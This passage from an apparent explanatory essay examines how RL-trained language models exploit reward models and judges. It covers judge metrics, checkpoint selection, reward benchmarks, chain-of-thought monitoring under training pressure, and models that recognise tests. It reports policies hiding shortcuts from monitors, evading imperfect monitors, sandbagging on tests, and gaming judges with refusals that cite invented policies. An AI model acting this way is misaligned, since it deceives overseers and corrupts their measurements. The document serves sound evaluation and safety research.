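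Call right answers that pass TP, wrong answers that pass FP, right answers that fail FN and wrong answers that fail TN. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The mathematics judge from the first section gave these results per 100 answers:

| | Before the exploit | After the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass (TP) | 54 | 45 |
| Wrong answers that pass (FP) | 8 | 47.5 |
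| Right answers that fail (FN) | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong answers that fail (TN) | 32 | 2.5 |
| Top of the fraction | 1,680 | −125 |
| Bottom of the fraction | 2,378 | 1,317 |
| MCC | 0.71 | −0.09 |

The pass rate rose over the same period, so the two measures moved in opposite directions.

The coefficient can fall because the policy has improved, even if it hasn't found an exploit. Suppose the judge keeps passing 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones while the policy's accuracy rises from 60% to 98%. The coefficient falls from 0.71 to 0.31 because, with so few wrong answers left, most of the answers the judge rejects are now right. The effect is small at moderate accuracy. At 75%, close to what the DeepMind policies reached, the coefficient for the same judge would be 0.68. Plotting the pass rates for right and wrong answers separately avoids the ambiguity, because an exploit raises the pass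 rate for wrong answers, while ordinary improvement changes neither rate.

### Held-out evaluators and how they get used up

Without ground truth, researchers usually substitute a held-out evaluator. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* has a good design for this. It uses one reward per training run, then scores the starting and trained models in several ways to see whether the estimated gain depends on the scorer. A gain that appears only under the training reward is probably an exploit of that reward.

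Their scorers include two judges of different sizes from one model family. Agreement between such judges is weak evidence, since related models tend to make the same mistakes. A more independent check would use a different method, such as running code or looking up a quoted source.

A stronger evaluator isn't necessarily harder to exploit. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gold evaluator gave top marks to refusals that cited an invented policy. Using another model to check the gold evaluator raises the same question about the new model, and this repeats until some check doesn't depend on a learned evaluator, such as the rules of a game, a program's output or a measurement. People can also supply independent labels, but persuasive answers can fool them too, especially when they have little time.

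Even a small number of outside labels can show how much a pass rate overstates accuracy. Suppose a held-out evaluator passes 9,200 of 10,000 responses. Experts examine a random 200 of those and find 60 wrong, so an estimated 30% of the passed responses are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 36%. Even if all 800 rejected responses were right, the policy's accuracy would be about 72%, far below the 92% pass rate. As with retraining, the sample has to come from the current policy.

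Developers can also bias a held-out evaluator's scores without training on it, by using those scores to choose a checkpoint. Suppose they save 20 equally good checkpoints and keep the one with the highest held-out score. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of one point, the winner will appear, on average, 1.9 points better than it is. Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes that bias.

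Choosing the checkpoint with the highest evaluator score is best-of-n selection applied to whole models. If some checkpoints use a trick that adds five points to that score, the winner will almost certainly be one of them. It will score well on new prompts too, so testing on new prompts won't reveal the problem. Chi and colleagues, for instance, chose checkpoints by their GPT-4o scores and then reported GPT-4o scores as a main result. The same selection happens more slowly when researchers adjust the learning rate or rewrite a prompt after seeing the held-out score.

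The remedy is to use one evaluator for training, another for choosing between checkpoints, and a third only for measuring the final result. If developers change the system in response to that result, they need a new third evaluator.

### Do reward-model benchmarks predict what happens in training?

Identifying a bad evaluator before training begins would avoid much wasted training. Many developers choose reward models by their benchmark scores. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher in chat, reasoning and safety. The benchmark's successor adds new human-written prompts, and the model must pick the best of four responses.

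*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its benchmark are a good guide to how well a reward model will perform in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because results also depended on the training set-up. The researchers suggest adapting the recipe used to build the top-ranked model to one's own training, rather than simply downloading the model.

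*R-Align* (2026) gives a striking example of two reward models with nearly equal benchmark scores:

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE preference | Policy trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 87.9 | 65.2 | no such collapse |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 88.5 | 65.1 | performance collapsed |

Reward rose steadily in both training runs. But the policy trained against RRM-32B collapsed in its average score across general, science, programming and instruction-following tasks, even though RRM-32B had scored slightly higher than the other reward model on two of the three benchmarks. The third benchmark comes from PPE, which was created to test whether such measures predict the results of training. A single pair of models can't show how often this happens, but it does rule out relying on a benchmark score alone.

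One reason for the mismatch is which responses the benchmark uses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy as how often a reward model ranks two outputs in the same order as the true reward. During training, the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs on the training prompts. If a benchmark uses very different prompts or outputs, its accuracy may be misleading. Liu and colleagues tested their judges on 738 examples from the same collection as the judges' training data. That test couldn't include the invented usage policies, because no model had learned to write them yet.

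Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of mistakes. Imagine two reward models that each rank 95 of 100 pairs correctly. One gets five pairs wrong by small margins, while the other overrates a particular kind of empty answer by ten points whenever it appears. Their accuracy is the same, but a policy can gain far more reward by exploiting the second.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, policies tended to fool the more accurate judges less, so benchmarks can help developers discard poor evaluators. A better way to choose among the good ones is to run a short trial with the intended policy and have people label its highest-scoring responses. *R-Align* proposes a benchmark that also examines the reasons a reward model gives for its choice.

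### When a measure becomes part of training

A measure can work well until developers include it in the reward. Suppose a policy sometimes takes shortcuts, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the task, and often mentions this in the reasoning it writes before answering. A monitor that reads the reasoning counts

reported shortcuts = shortcuts taken × share mentioned

If the policy takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 80% of them, the monitor counts 80. The count could fall to 40 because the policy takes only 50 shortcuts and still mentions 80% of them, or because it still takes 100 but mentions only 40%. A penalty based on the count would shrink by the same amount in both cases.

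Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts unintentionally affected a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google uses this example to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

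OpenAI had found something similar in experiments published in March 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that basing part of the reward on a monitor's assessment of the agents' chain of thought (CoT), their written reasoning, made them more capable and better behaved when the training pressure was low. With too much pressure, the agents kept exploiting the reward but hid their intent. The researchers therefore suggest giving up some of the possible gains to keep the reasoning informative.

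A model's reasoning can become less useful even when training doesn't penalise its content. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a model that had to keep track of coin flips. A penalty for length led it to use abbreviations so ambiguous that readers could no longer follow its reasoning.

Some evidence can remain useful after an accident of this kind. When OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during training, it investigated the consequences. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying those models. The reviewer still saw perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models not to mention worrying goals. Redwood was more critical of repeated accidents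 at Anthropic. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these accidents make it harder to tell how well aligned current models are, but notes that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on the models' reasoning.

The same applies to any learned evaluator in an arms race. Once developers have used it to improve a policy, they need a different evaluator to measure that policy.

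### Models that recognise tests

All of these checks assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can tell the difference, even a well-designed test can overstate its robustness. Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests and never fails those, but otherwise fails as often as it does in use. Then

failure rate in use = measured failure rate / (1 − r)

For a measured failure rate of 2%, this gives:

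| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 95% | 40% |

A larger test of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 2% more precisely. A new adversary wouldn't help either if it always attacked in an environment the model could recognise as a test.

Training can create this difference without anyone intending it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose, for illustration, that finishing the task earns 1, a detected violation brings a penalty of 5, and the agent can finish only by breaking the rule. If the monitor catches 30% of violations, breaking the rule earns 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 on average, so the agent does better to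 obey and earn nothing. If further training teaches the agent to evade the monitor, so that only 10% of violations are caught, breaking the rule earns 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average.

Separate safety training may not correct this. Baum argues that an agent able to distinguish safety training from ordinary task training can learn to follow the rules only during safety training. The argument is theoretical, but Baum connects it to the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack despite safety instructions it appeared to understand. The incident shows that a model can appear to understand rules and still break them, but not that this model had recognised its safety tests.

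An arms race could also teach a defender to distinguish simulated settings from real ones. If its training attacks all arrive in simulated inboxes with invented companies and unusually tidy files, training rewards the defender for being suspicious in such settings. The defender would then resist new attacks in the same simulator but be less careful in a real inbox.

Developers have begun to account for evaluation awareness in testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers it, along with deliberate underperformance, in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model that recognised such a test could do badly on purpose, leading developers to underestimate its capabilities.

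A model's written reasoning may mention that a situation looks like a test. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, lists catching such mentions among the main uses of reading a model's reasoning, but warns that the method may be fragile. Length penalties can shorten the reasoning, and larger models may depend on it less. Accidentally training on the reasoning, as in the Google run, could also teach a model to stop mentioning tests while still recognising them.

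Developers can also build tests from real tasks, with the same tools and untidy files, and measure whether the model behaves differently when obvious signs of a test are added or removed. If a defender resists 98% of attacks in the simulator and 90% of the same attacks in copies of real inboxes, the first figure overstates its robustness. The second figure might too if the model can still tell that the copies are tests, so developers would also need outside labels on a sample of its actual work.
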